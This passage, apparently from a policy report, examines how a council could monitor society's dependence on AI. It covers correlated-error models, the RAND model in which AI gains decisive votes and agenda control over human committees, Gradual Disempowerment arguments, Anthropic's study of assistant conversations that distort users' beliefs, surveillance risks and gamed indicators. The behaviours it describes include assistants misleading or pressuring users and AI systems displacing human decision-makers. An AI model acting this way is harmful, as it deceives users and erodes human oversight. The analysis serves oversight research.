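The estimate of ρ comes from comparing the returns of pairs of funds. Returns differed 36% less between two funds that used AI than between two that did not. In the model, an error that two funds share cancels out when one return is subtracted from the other, which leaves 1 − ρ² of the usual variation. A ρ of 0.60 leaves 0.64, which matches the 36% reduction. The calculation assumes that the errors AI funds do not share are as large as human errors. If AI funds are more accurate, their returns would also differ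 less, and ρ would be lower than 0.60.

The other two estimates are weaker. For β, Meng and Chen measured how much of the gap between a stock's price and its estimated value persists from one period to the next. They acknowledge that investors learning about a company would produce a similar pattern, and they call β the least directly identified of their parameters. They inferred φ, the share of institutions that use AI, from how similar large US managers' holdings had become. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–16 to 0.100 in 2016–22. Index funds and the boom in large technology stocks could have caused some of that rise. Meng and Chen ran several tests to rule out such explanations, and they call the remaining evidence that AI was the cause suggestive. The comparison ends in 2022, before most firms used today's shared language models.

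To turn the three terms into a measure of danger, the model divides their product by λ′, which is how far the price moves when investors trade. The result, r, is the size of each round of selling relative to the one before. Adding up all the rounds gives a multiplier:

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, so the multiplier is between 1.18 and 1.54. In the worst cases, the gap between price and true value would be 18% to 54% larger than in a market without AI investors. They call this increase significant compared with the extra capital of up to 2.5% that Basel III requires of banks in boom years. The comparison is misleading because the capital requirement is a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, while their figure is a percentage increase in a loss.

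The index is also less informative than the multiplier, because it omits λ′. If the three estimates were exact, an index of 0.12 would correspond to an 18% increase if λ′ were 0.78 and a 54% increase if it were 0.34. Meng and Chen claim that the risk accelerates as more institutions adopt AI, because λ′ falls. They describe this fall as a loss of market depth, but they define the main part of λ′ as the inverse of depth, so a fall should mean the market absorbs trades more easily. Until they resolve this, the claim of acceleration is doubtful.

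The model's treatment of lost skill is its most useful part for a dependence council. Simulated fund managers who rely on AI get worse at judging investments, so going back to human judgement becomes less attractive the longer they wait. The move to AI took about eight years and the move back more than fifteen. Capping the weight managers could give AI advice at 70% reduced volatility by 26%, the best result for any single measure, while slowing trading made matters worse. The model's rate of skill loss came from general research on memory and skill, not from observation of fund managers.

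The index would not work outside markets. Hospitals do not trade scans, so β, and therefore the whole index, would be zero even if all 20 hospitals were wrong together. A council could also try to estimate correlation and skill loss, but it would need a different formula for each sector.

### From one AI agent to a population

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, examines AI agents that act for many institutions. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but wrote in a personal capacity. They start with how a bank manages the risk of a single model. Adapting the formula for expected losses on a loan, they calculate one agent's expected harm as the chance of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and by how much the agent can reach. When many agents run on the same model, Nagaraj and Lee calculate how bad the worst outcomes would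 be if all the agents had the same fault, rather than trying to predict which one will fail.

In their main example, each agent's own faults cause an average of 0.15 units of harm. In 3% of cases a shared fault, such as a bad update, adds 1 unit to every agent. The average harm is therefore 0.18. To measure the danger, they use expected shortfall, which is the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. In a large population the separate faults average out to 0.15 in every case. The shared fault occurs in three of every five of the worst cases, so the expected shortfall is:

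0.15 + (3/5 × 1) = 0.75

That figure is about four times the average harm. Adding more agents does not reduce the figure, because each new agent has the same fault. Without the shared fault, it would fall towards 0.15 as the population grew.

Faults can also spread from agent to agent. If each compromised agent passes the fault to fewer than one other on average, the fault dies out. If each passes it to two, it can reach about 80% of the population. Dividing the agents into 16 isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 5% of all agents.

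Nagaraj and Lee show that using a different model for each agent may not solve the problem of the shared fault. Suppose each agent copies part of what its peers do, and copies more when conditions are bad. In normal times agents pass on 10% of their peers' average harm, which raises the population's average from 0.15 to about 0.17. Under stress they pass on 60%, and the average rises to 0.375. If stress occurs 3% of the time, the expected shortfall (the average harm in the worst cases) is about 0.29, against an overall average of 0.17, even though no two agents share a model. A council that counted only the models in use would miss this risk.

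Whether agents behave this way is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption a conjecture, and the one experiment they discuss in detail did not test agents under stress. Language models without special instructions followed the crowd less than finance professionals had, and followed their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. When researchers told them to maximise profit, the models began to copy each other where copying was profitable.

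Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion that monitoring cannot remove the risk also rests partly on their assumption that checks detect an irreversible action, such as an irrevocable payment, only after it has happened. Under that assumption, detection cannot help. This is reasonable for a payment that clears in seconds, but it does not apply to a council that notices years in advance that most banks are moving to the same model. Such a council could support the limits on shared dependence that Nagaraj and Lee recommend.

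Meng and Chen made rough estimates of their three terms from market data. Nagaraj and Lee did not calibrate any of their numbers to real systems, and describe them as "existence proofs of structure, not as forecasts". The figure of 0.75 shows that a shared fault can dominate the worst cases, but it does not estimate the danger in any real bank.

### Counting who can decide

Human influence needs a different kind of model, because correlation does not measure it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for RAND, a US research organisation, uses social choice theory, the study of how individual choices combine into collective ones. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group that can settle a decision if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A minimal coalition is a decisive one that would lose this power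 if any member left.

Three proposed metrics measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal coalitions are, and who belongs to them. A committee of five that votes by majority shows why the third metric is needed. Any three members can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens to these coalitions as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | With one AI | With two AIs | With three AIs |
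|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

The number and size of minimal coalitions never change, so the shift shows only in their membership. With two AI seats, the three people on the committee can still decide anything they all agree on. When AI takes a third seat, the two remaining people need an AI's vote to decide anything, and the AIs can decide everything without them. Although this step adds only one seat, as the previous one did, it leaves people unable to reverse the arrangement by themselves.

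Reliance on the same model makes the loss of influence worse. Suppose a committee has three people and two AI members that run on the same model and always vote alike. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, the AIs lose only when all three people vote against them, which happens one time in eight. They are therefore on the winning side 87.5% of the time, compared with about 69% for each member of a committee of five independent voters.

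Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI can reduce human influence. People can lose their place in decisions (human disenfranchisement), AI systems can gain one (AI enfranchisement), or AI systems can determine which options reach the people who decide (AI agenda control). Counting votes would not detect agenda control. If five people choose between two suppliers that an AI picked from a list of fifty, all ten minimal coalitions are still human. They would also all be human if the five people always accepted the AI's recommendation. To use the model, a monitor would have to study how decisions are made in practice, not only who has a formal vote.

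In the model, the process ends when a single minimal coalition can decide everything. That coalition could be a human dictator or an AI system, so a monitor would again have to check who belongs to it. Moon and Boudreaux want monitors to track how close institutions are to this endpoint.

They make four recommendations. Researchers should develop tests of how AI systems affect human decision-making, as well as tests of what the systems can do. Policymakers should consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Organisations and governments should track who belongs to decisive coalitions over time, because each change may look minor on its own. Organisations should also check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the expertise to do so. A dependence council could track the coalitions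 and ask organisations for evidence that they could restore human decision-making. The recommendations don't require a new body, but someone would have to collect the counts the model defines from real institutions.

### How losses of influence could reinforce each other

Kulveit and colleagues look beyond a single committee to the economy, culture and the state. They claim that when people lose influence over one of these, their influence over the others weakens too.

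The argument begins with the economy. Wages account for about 60% of US output, and consumer spending for about 70%. People can steer production because they earn money by working and then choose how to spend it. If AI takes over most work, that income shrinks unless governments redistribute wealth. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to do, so fewer could take the work back.

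The effects then spread to politics and culture. A state that raises most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens and has less reason to represent them. AI also gives the state new ways to influence what people think, which makes it harder for them to organise. Since AI companies would also use their wealth in politics and culture, attempts to protect people's influence in one of these areas or in the economy would meet resistance from the other two.

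Kulveit and colleagues answer two objections to their own argument. The first is that new technology has usually made people better off. They reply that this was because economies and states still needed people. Another objection is that people would notice the process and stop it, but they argue that the institutions people would use to do so would be losing their independence at the same time.

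A more basic objection is to their premise that AI will become a competitive substitute for people in almost every role. They note that labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for more than a century, through electrification and the arrival of the computer. They argue that earlier machines replaced narrow tasks and let people move to more complex work, whereas AI could do that work too. If it cannot, or if people insist on human judges, nurses and teachers, economies will still need people and much of the argument fails.

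It is also uncertain whether people need to be economically useful to keep political influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in democracies compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in societies where most other adults work and pay taxes. States with large oil revenues are a closer comparison, and their records differ. Several Gulf monarchies have never become democracies, but Norway was one before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if they exist before it begins.

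AI could also increase people's influence. The tenant whose benefit stopped might use an AI system to find the relevant rule and write a better appeal than she could alone. Kulveit and colleagues think that making AI faithfully serve its designers would not be enough to prevent the decline, because the pressures come from competition between companies and states. But they have not shown that the losses would outweigh such gains.

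The claim that the process would feed on itself depends on how strongly the three areas affect each other. Suppose that a loss of influence in any one area causes a loss x times as large in each of the other two. Each round of losses is 2x times the size of the round before. If x is 0.2, the total loss levels off at about 1.7 times the original. If x is 0.4, it levels off at 5 times the original. If x is 0.5 or more, the total keeps growing without limit. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links exist, but they do not estimate their strength, which the prediction of an irreversible decline depends on.

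Their account is hard to test with ordinary economic statistics, because they expect that the economy could grow quickly while people lose control of it. They call for work to estimate the degree of disempowerment, and Moon and Boudreaux's metrics could be a start. If people's part in important decisions stayed the same for years while AI use rose sharply, that would be evidence against the argument.

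### From the models to a council

The hospital arithmetic is enough to justify looking at the whole system, because it holds for any group whose mistakes are correlated, and no member can work out the correlation from its own records. The finance models describe plausible ways correlated mistakes could grow, and the work on human influence shows that a small change in who decides can have a large effect. None of this work shows that the correlation is dangerously high in any sector today.

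Experience is unlikely to show soon how often shared AI faults occur. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, a typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last. If the chance of a shared AI fault were 3% a year, a country would still have a 54% chance of going 20 years without one. At 1% a year, it would have an 82% chance. Twenty years without a fault would therefore do little to distinguish these two rates. Yet in Nagaraj and Lee's example, lowering the chance of a shared fault from 3% to 1% would cut the expected shortfall from 0.75 to 0.35. A monitor would have to rely on drills, comparisons of how different systems err, and openly stated assumptions.

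The models also do not show who should do the monitoring. A health regulator could estimate how often hospitals' systems err together, and a national statistics office could survey who makes decisions in public agencies. Whether they would do so depends on how existing institutions work.

A dependence council that analysed its reports with the model most hospitals use could overlook the same cases as the hospitals. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a similar risk in finance. They warn that if financial authorities rely on the same AI system for their analysis, they may discover the resulting fragility only once a crisis has begun. They recommend that authorities use several systems from different vendors, trained on different data.

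## What data on AI use can measure, and the risk of surveillance

To use the models in the previous section, a council would need to know how many organisations share an AI system, how long they would take to manage without it, and who makes the decisions around it. Statistical agencies, AI companies and financial regulators already collect a lot of data on AI, but nearly all of it describes use.

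### Business surveys

The US Census Bureau runs one of the largest regular surveys of AI use. Every two weeks it sends a questionnaire to about 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its pool, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks, as Willison explained in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of businesses reported using AI in at least one business function. A year earlier the figure was 17.3%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the bureau's results.

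Other counts from 2026 are much higher. More than half of American businesses paid for an AI product in September, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that 66% of small businesses used AI, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Goldman Sachs put the share at 86% among small firms in its own training programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

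The numbers differ partly because they cover different groups. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 of the programme's alumni, and the FRED figure appears to come from Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses. Neither group is likely to be representative of American firms as a whole.

The headline Census figure counts each firm once, whether it is a bakery with three staff or a bank with 50,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Workers also use AI that their employers may not know about. About 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). A council would learn more from the employee-weighted figure than from the headline figure, and more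 still if it weighted each organisation by the number of people it serves, since a small water company can matter more than a large advertising agency.

Small changes in a survey question can also affect the results more than real changes in AI use do. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes that September. The bureau then broadened the question to any business function, and by February the share was around 30%, so the two series can't be joined. In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with a presidential executive order. This change has made little visible difference so far. In the last survey before it, 24.6% of businesses answered yes, compared with 24.2% in the first one after.

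Firms predict their own uptake of AI fairly well. In late 2025, slightly more than a fifth said they would be using it six months later, and by the spring of 2026 about 21% were, according to a government working paper described by TechInformed (2026). In 2023 they had been too optimistic, expecting the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter when it grew by 14%. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match between plans and use in the first half of 2025. Surveys could therefore give a council some warning of rising use. It is harder for firms to predict how they would cope without AI, since few have tried.

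The Goldman Sachs survey shows that AI use can be much more common than dependence on it. Of the small firms that used AI, only 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations, or about 15% of all the firms surveyed. Among the users, 84% had not changed the size of their workforce because of AI. A firm that has kept its staff may find it easier to stop using AI, though the staff may be out of practice.

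One of the Chamber of Commerce's questions comes closer to measuring dependence. Among small businesses that used AI, 78% said that limiting access would slow their growth, and 75% said it would hurt their profits. But the Chamber has an interest in showing that restrictions would hurt business, and the answers don't show how large the losses would be or how long they would last. A better question would be: "If your AI tools stopped working tomorrow, how many working days would pass before you could run your payroll without them, and who would do it?" The Census Bureau could ask this in its AI supplement, a set of extra questions that already covers 15 business functions, staff training and changes in workflow, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

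### Conversation logs

AI companies keep records of what people ask their systems to do, and these provide much more detailed evidence than any survey. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain listed Anthropic as their affiliation. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

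The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or with actions that did not fit their values. Their example is a resident who has to take a position on a plan to clear a forest. An AI assistant might mislead her about what lives there, pressure her into putting development first, or draft a public comment that misstates her view. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm, on a four-level scale from none to severe.

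A small AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for the three kinds of distortion and for four conditions that might make them worse, including dependence on the assistant. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading people's messages.

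Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant could badly distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 daily cases. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret after sending a message the assistant had written. They found people acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taking actions they regretted or that clashed with their values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because many people who regret something will never tell the assistant.

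About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software, which made up roughly 40% of all traffic. If programmers used the assistant more, the overall rate would fall even though conversations about relationships were as risky as before, so a council would have to publish the rates by subject.

User complaints would be a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Such conversations also became more common in that set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the kinds of people who send ratings may have changed.

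Severe cases are so rare that their exact rate is uncertain. When the researchers compared Claude's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of each other, but the scale had only four levels, and a conversation rated "moderate" by one and "severe" by the other would still meet that standard. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure. The first stage also made errors in the other direction, losing roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

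For a dependence council, the bigger limitation is that Sharma and colleagues do not treat the loss of a skill as disempowerment in itself. They compare it to forgetting how to navigate by the stars after buying a satellite navigation device. That is reasonable for a person, but the council would be looking for organisations whose staff have all forgotten how to do payroll. The study did rate each user's dependence on the assistant, but it based the ratings on what people wrote, such as "I can't get through my day without you", and not on how they managed when they had to do without it.

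The logs would also show little about human influence over institutions. The tenant whose benefit stopped might have an excellent conversation with an AI assistant about her appeal and still find that no one at the office can change the decision.

Only Anthropic could have done this study, because only Anthropic has the data. The study covers one week of Anthropic's consumer conversations, about 60% of them with a single model. Privacy rules restricted the researchers to one transcript at a time, so they could not follow a person from a first question to daily reliance. They published the instructions they gave to the rating model, and a council could require other AI companies to apply them to their own logs, which would at least make the results comparable.

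### Metrics for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose economic, cultural and political indicators that cover more than individual conversations, but they leave open how anyone would collect the data for most of them. The table adds a judgement on what a council could do today.

| Metric | Could a council collect it now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of output | Yes, from national statistics | Does not reveal who makes decisions |
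| AI's share of output | No | Needs a new category in national accounts, separate from labour and capital |
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes | Partly, through company surveys | Managers who approve every AI recommendation may call the decisions their own |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | Partly, from company accounts | Firms may not record which purchases a person checked |
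| Share of popular content that people made | Partly, from samples | Much work is a mixture of both |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | Yes, from surveys or AI companies' logs | Requires very personal information |
| Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it | Yes, from published laws | Laws were complex long before AI |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services | Partly, from public agencies | Security services would keep much of it secret |
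| Whether democratic processes still affect outcomes | Not directly | No agreed measure |

The metrics that are easiest to collect are mostly the poorest measures of human influence. Labour's share of output could hold steady for years while managers handed over their decisions to AI, and a tax code can be hard to follow even if people wrote every line. Kulveit and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty when they ask how anyone could distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. A lawyer who uses AI to read twice as many cases and a lawyer who signs whatever it drafts might use it for the same number of hours.

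Household surveys give a rough indication of displacement. In June 2025 the Census Bureau asked Americans how their households used AI, and 4.5% had used it instead of hiring a person, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). The survey counted this separately from looking something up, which 35% had done. But it covers only households, so it misses displacement inside companies and public agencies.

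In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose combining many such measures into one index of how much power AI companies, governments, users and other groups have over each other. They argue that a single measure could focus policymakers' attention, as the Human Development Index did by looking beyond national income. Their index is still a concept. They recommend that experts and affected groups choose its contents using the Delphi method, which involves repeated rounds of anonymous questions and feedback.

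They also warn that a badly built index can mislead people and hide failures, and that power is hard to reduce to a single number. Dependence is hard to reduce to one number too. Suppose an index averages two scores out of 100, one for how much a sector uses AI and one for how hard it would be to go back to working without it. If hospitals score 90 and 10, and courts score 10 and 90, both get an index of 50, although hospitals could go back easily and courts could not. A dashboard avoids this problem by showing indicators separately. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website inspired by the idea of gradual disempowerment, does this with measures of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. A council would still have to choose which indicators to include.

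### What financial authorities collect

Financial authorities have come closest to measuring dependence itself. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* set out indicators its members could use and reported a survey of what they were already doing. The survey drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

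To measure adoption, the board suggests inventories of what financial institutions use AI for, broken down by activity, type of AI and importance to the business. Where inventories are too expensive, authorities can use indirect signs such as patents, job advertisements and technology spending. To measure concentration, they could count the critical services that rely on one AI provider or on a group of closely connected ones. They could also track providers' market shares in models, chips, cloud computing and data, and how much institutions rely on AI services from particular countries. Data on reliance by country would have been useful in June, when an order from Washington took two models offline.

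Substitutability is how easily an institution could replace one AI service with another. The board's indicators for it include the price and performance of rival services, the number of competitors, and the cost and time of switching. The board also suggests counting firms that buy chips, cloud computing and models as a package from one company, because they may find it harder to leave.

Time to switch comes closest of these indicators to measuring dependence, but it measures how quickly an organisation could move to another AI supplier, not how quickly it could return to working without AI. It also doesn't show whether the other supplier has room. In the earlier example of the three regulators, every organisation could have reported a switching time of one day, and 800 of them would still have had no supplier able to take them.

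The board found that monitoring was at an early stage. Most authorities collected some data on adoption, but fewer than half did so every year, and none more often. A few asked which AI services were critical, and these tended to rely on the institutions' own judgement. The board saw little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily those services could be replaced. Authorities had no direct measures of how different institutions' AI models affect each other, so they could infer correlated reliance only from indirect signs, such as the number of firms using the same model.

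Some firms report a model they bought and modified as a third-party model, while others report it as their own. Two banks with identical systems could therefore appear to rely on outsiders to different degrees. Voluntary surveys can also mislead, because the firms that choose to answer may differ from those that don't.

British surveys show what better data might look like. In 2024, financial firms told the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that third parties had implemented 33% of their AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier. The three most common model providers accounted for 44% of those named, up from 18%. But firms rated only about 16% of the third-party uses as highly important to their business. On these figures, shared reliance was growing quickly in areas that firms could mostly do without. The data are two years old, and firms rated the importance of their own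 uses.

Financial supervisors know which firms they oversee and can legally require many of them to answer questions. If even they had only begun to measure dependence on AI by 2025, a council would have less to start with in sectors that have no regulator.

### Evidence from withdrawals

A more direct way to measure dependence is to see what happens when people lose access to an AI system. The board cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in share trading, including its volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. Investors do not choose when ChatGPT fails, so outages are better evidence than a comparison of investors who use AI with those who do not, since the two groups may differ in many other ways. The test is still imperfect because outages may be more likely when demand is high, and demand may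 be high because the markets are already busy.

A longer test came in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared software developers in Italy with others in Europe, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 developers, output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools for getting around internet blocks. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 developers, by contrast, the less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code, and the experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's launch, before most developers had reorganised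 their work around it.

Ranking organisations by the results of short withdrawals can even put them in the wrong order. In the earlier example, Firm A uses AI in 90% of its tasks but could return to manual work within a day, while Firm B uses AI in only 20% but would need 120 days to replace its lost staff. The table shows the working days each would lose in an outage.

| Length of outage | Firm A's loss | Firm B's loss |
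|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9 days | 0.2 days |
| 4.5 days | 0.9 days | 0.9 days |
| 20 days | 0.9 days | 4 days |
| 120 days | 0.9 days | 24 days |

In a study of a one-day outage, Firm A would appear more than four times as dependent as Firm B. It would take an outage of more than four and a half days to show that Firm B had more to lose, and most outages are much shorter.

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted longer, but the model was too new for many organisations to depend on it. Anthropic also withdrew only its two newest models, so most customers could presumably return to an older one. Comparing their work before and after the suspension would therefore measure how much the latest model improved on its predecessor, not the effect of working without AI.

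Planned drills could fill some of the gap. A council might choose 50 hospitals at random and have each one switch off a non-urgent AI system for a day, then record which tasks stopped. To estimate the effect of a longer outage, it would also need to ask how many people the hospital still employed who had done those tasks by hand. A similar test could measure human influence. An auditor might insert 100 deliberately wrong recommendations into a benefits office's AI system, with safeguards to stop any of them from taking effect. Catching 90 would show that staff review was a useful check, while catching only five would show that staff were mostly approving whatever the system decided.

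### Records that could expose people

Much of the data a council needs would pose little risk to individuals. A hospital can report how many days it could run without its AI records system without identifying any patient. These reports would still be sensitive, because an attacker could use a list of hospitals with no fallback to choose targets. The surveillance objection is much stronger for conversation logs and for records of how individual employees make decisions.

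The patterns Sharma and colleagues found show how intimate the logs are. Some users asked the assistant to confirm that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. Others asked for permission to make basic daily decisions, or wanted word-for-word messages to send to a partner. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The researchers published only group-level summaries, but anyone with the original logs could search them for individual users.

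Logs could also reveal political views that people have never made public. The resident who asks an assistant for help with a comment on the forest plan leaves a record of her opinion, and perhaps of arguments she decided not to use. A government that wanted the plan to succeed could search the logs for everyone who had drafted an objection. It could also search for people who had complained about the police, asked about joining a union or sought advice on claiming asylum. Sharma and colleagues note that members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. The logs might therefore contain an opposition party's drafts.

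Workplace records could be used to punish staff for overturning AI decisions. To find out whether staff can really overturn these decisions, a council would want to know how often they do. The most accurate source would be a record of every case, including the caseworker's name and whether they accepted the recommendation. A minister who wanted to cut spending could use that record to find the caseworkers who most often restored people's benefits, and have their managers discipline them. Other staff would then learn to accept the system's recommendations, which would weaken the human check the council was trying to measure.

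Private employers could misuse such records too. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it. Staff at those firms might not learn that their employer objected to a use of AI until the council's records had exposed them for it.

A state could reuse the data in several ways. Parliament could pass a law opening the council's files to the tax or immigration authorities. The police could demand a copy for one investigation and keep it for others. Officials could identify people by combining the files with other records, even if the council had removed their names. For example, a file that gives a user's town and lists her as a vet would identify her if the town has only one.

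AI companies already hold these logs, and governments can demand some of them through the courts. The council would add to the danger if it created one permanent collection covering every company, with a legal duty to keep it up to date. People who knew about the collection might stop asking about sensitive subjects or switch to AI models that run on their own computers. The data would then become less accurate on the subjects where people had the most to fear.

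### Protections and their cost in accuracy

The simplest protection against surveillance is to rely on surveys of organisations and collect no logs. Surveys would cover most of what a council needs to know about dependence, including which suppliers organisations use, what they would do in an outage and whether anyone could take over the work. But managers can report only what they know. They may be unaware of the AI tools their staff use, and they may overestimate how many of their employees could still do a job by hand. Drills at a few organisations would show how inaccurate the answers were.

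Sampling would reduce the number of people whose records the council handles, but it measures rare problems poorly. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, a problem with a true rate of 0.076% would appear about eight times. With the margin of error, the estimate would range from about 0.04% to 0.15%, so the council could not tell whether the rate had halved or doubled. With 1.5 million conversations, as in the study of Claude's users, the range narrows to between 0.07% and 0.08%.

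Surveying only a sample of organisations can also hide shared reliance. Suppose five small power companies depend on the same little-known AI supplier, and the council surveys one company in ten. There is a 92% chance that it will survey at most one of the five and so miss that they share a supplier. A council would do better to survey every organisation in critical sectors such as power, health and payments, and a sample elsewhere.

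AI companies could instead analyse their own logs and send the council only totals. The study of Claude's users worked roughly this way and shows that a company can learn a lot without its researchers reading individual messages. However, the council would have to trust the companies' methods. It could test those methods on conversations from volunteers, but volunteers probably differ from other users.

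Totals also lose detail. Companies would normally withhold figures for very small groups to prevent anyone from being identified. If a region's only three hospitals all used the same model, that rule would hide the shared dependence the council is looking for. Each company would also see only its own customers, so it could not tell whether a hospital had a second supplier, or whether a thousand other organisations had named that supplier as their fallback. Cryptographic methods can add up figures from several companies without revealing any one company's data, but they cannot check whether the original figures were right.

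Purpose limits are legal rules that let the council use data only to monitor dependence. They would stop it from linking its records to other data, such as hospital death rates or tax returns, which might show how much harm an outage had done. They also last only as long as the law does. The executive order that changed the Census Bureau's questions shows that a government can quickly change how a statistical agency works, although the order exposed nobody's answers.

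Data minimisation means collecting only what a stated purpose requires. A council might ask each hospital for the name of its AI supplier, the number of days it could manage without the system and the number of staff able to take over, without ever requesting a patient file or a conversation. Such limited data is hard to reinterpret when definitions change. The Census Bureau had asked businesses only whether they used AI to produce goods or services, so when it broadened the question it could not work out how businesses would have answered the new version in earlier surveys. A council that kept only a few simple answers would have the same trouble whenever it improved its questions.

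To measure human influence without building a database, a council could send inspectors to watch an office handle a day's cases. The inspectors would record how many of the AI's decisions staff changed, but not who changed them. Staff might overrule the AI more often than usual while being watched, so the visits would tend to overstate people's influence.

Expiry clauses could require the council to delete its records after a few years, or end its right to collect them unless parliament renewed the law. If parliament let the law lapse, the data would have a gap. Deleting records would cause a less obvious problem, because dependence may build up over many years, as it did in Meng and Chen's simulation of fund managers. A council that deleted individual records after three years could keep its annual totals, but it could not track any one hospital for longer than that. If 10% of hospitals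 reported having no fallback every year for a decade, the council could not tell from the totals whether the same hospitals had lacked one throughout or a different 10% had lacked one each year.

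## How watched indicators get gamed and give false reassurance

An accurate indicator can become misleading once organisations have something to gain from it. Suppose a government wants people to stay in charge of AI-assisted decisions, and the council tracks this by the share of decisions that a human signs off. A benefits office makes 1,000 decisions a day and has one reviewer. If she works eight hours without a break, she has 28.8 seconds for each decision. She can sign them all and bring the indicator to 100%, even though she has little time to check any of them.

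If reading a file properly takes six minutes, she can read 80 in an eight-hour day. Reading all 1,000 would take 100 hours, or 12.5 reviewers working a full day. An office with 13 reviewers would pay 13 salaries and report the same 100% as the office with one.

The indicator can even rank offices the wrong way round. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, and the reviewer who skims everything spots one error in ten, so she corrects four. In a neighbouring office with the same workload and the same number of errors, the reviewer spends her day on the 80 files that look most doubtful, which contain 20 of the errors. She spots nine in ten of those and corrects 18. The council would record 100% for the first office and 8% for the second.

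### Why a number changes once it matters

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when the authorities start using it as a means of control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. When caseworkers signed files because they had read them, a signature was a fair indicator of human influence. Once the office has to get 100% of files signed, staff sign to meet the target whether or not they have read anything, and this can happen without anyone lying.

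How much an indicator gets distorted depends on what an organisation gains from a better number, and on how much easier it is to change the number than to make the real improvement. A hospital has little reason to misreport the name of its AI supplier. If the law made hospitals pay for a backup of every "critical" AI system, managers would have a reason to call fewer systems critical. British financial firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly important. They were also judging themselves, though less depended on their answers than would in the hospital example.

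Extra rules often just lead reviewers to game the indicators in new ways. If the council required six minutes per file, reviewers could leave each file open for six minutes while doing something else. If it expected them to overturn 5% of decisions, they could reverse trivial ones. A test in which an auditor plants wrong recommendations is harder to game, because reviewers have to find the errors to score. But an office that knew the test date could put its best people on duty that day.

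### How large banks lower their scores

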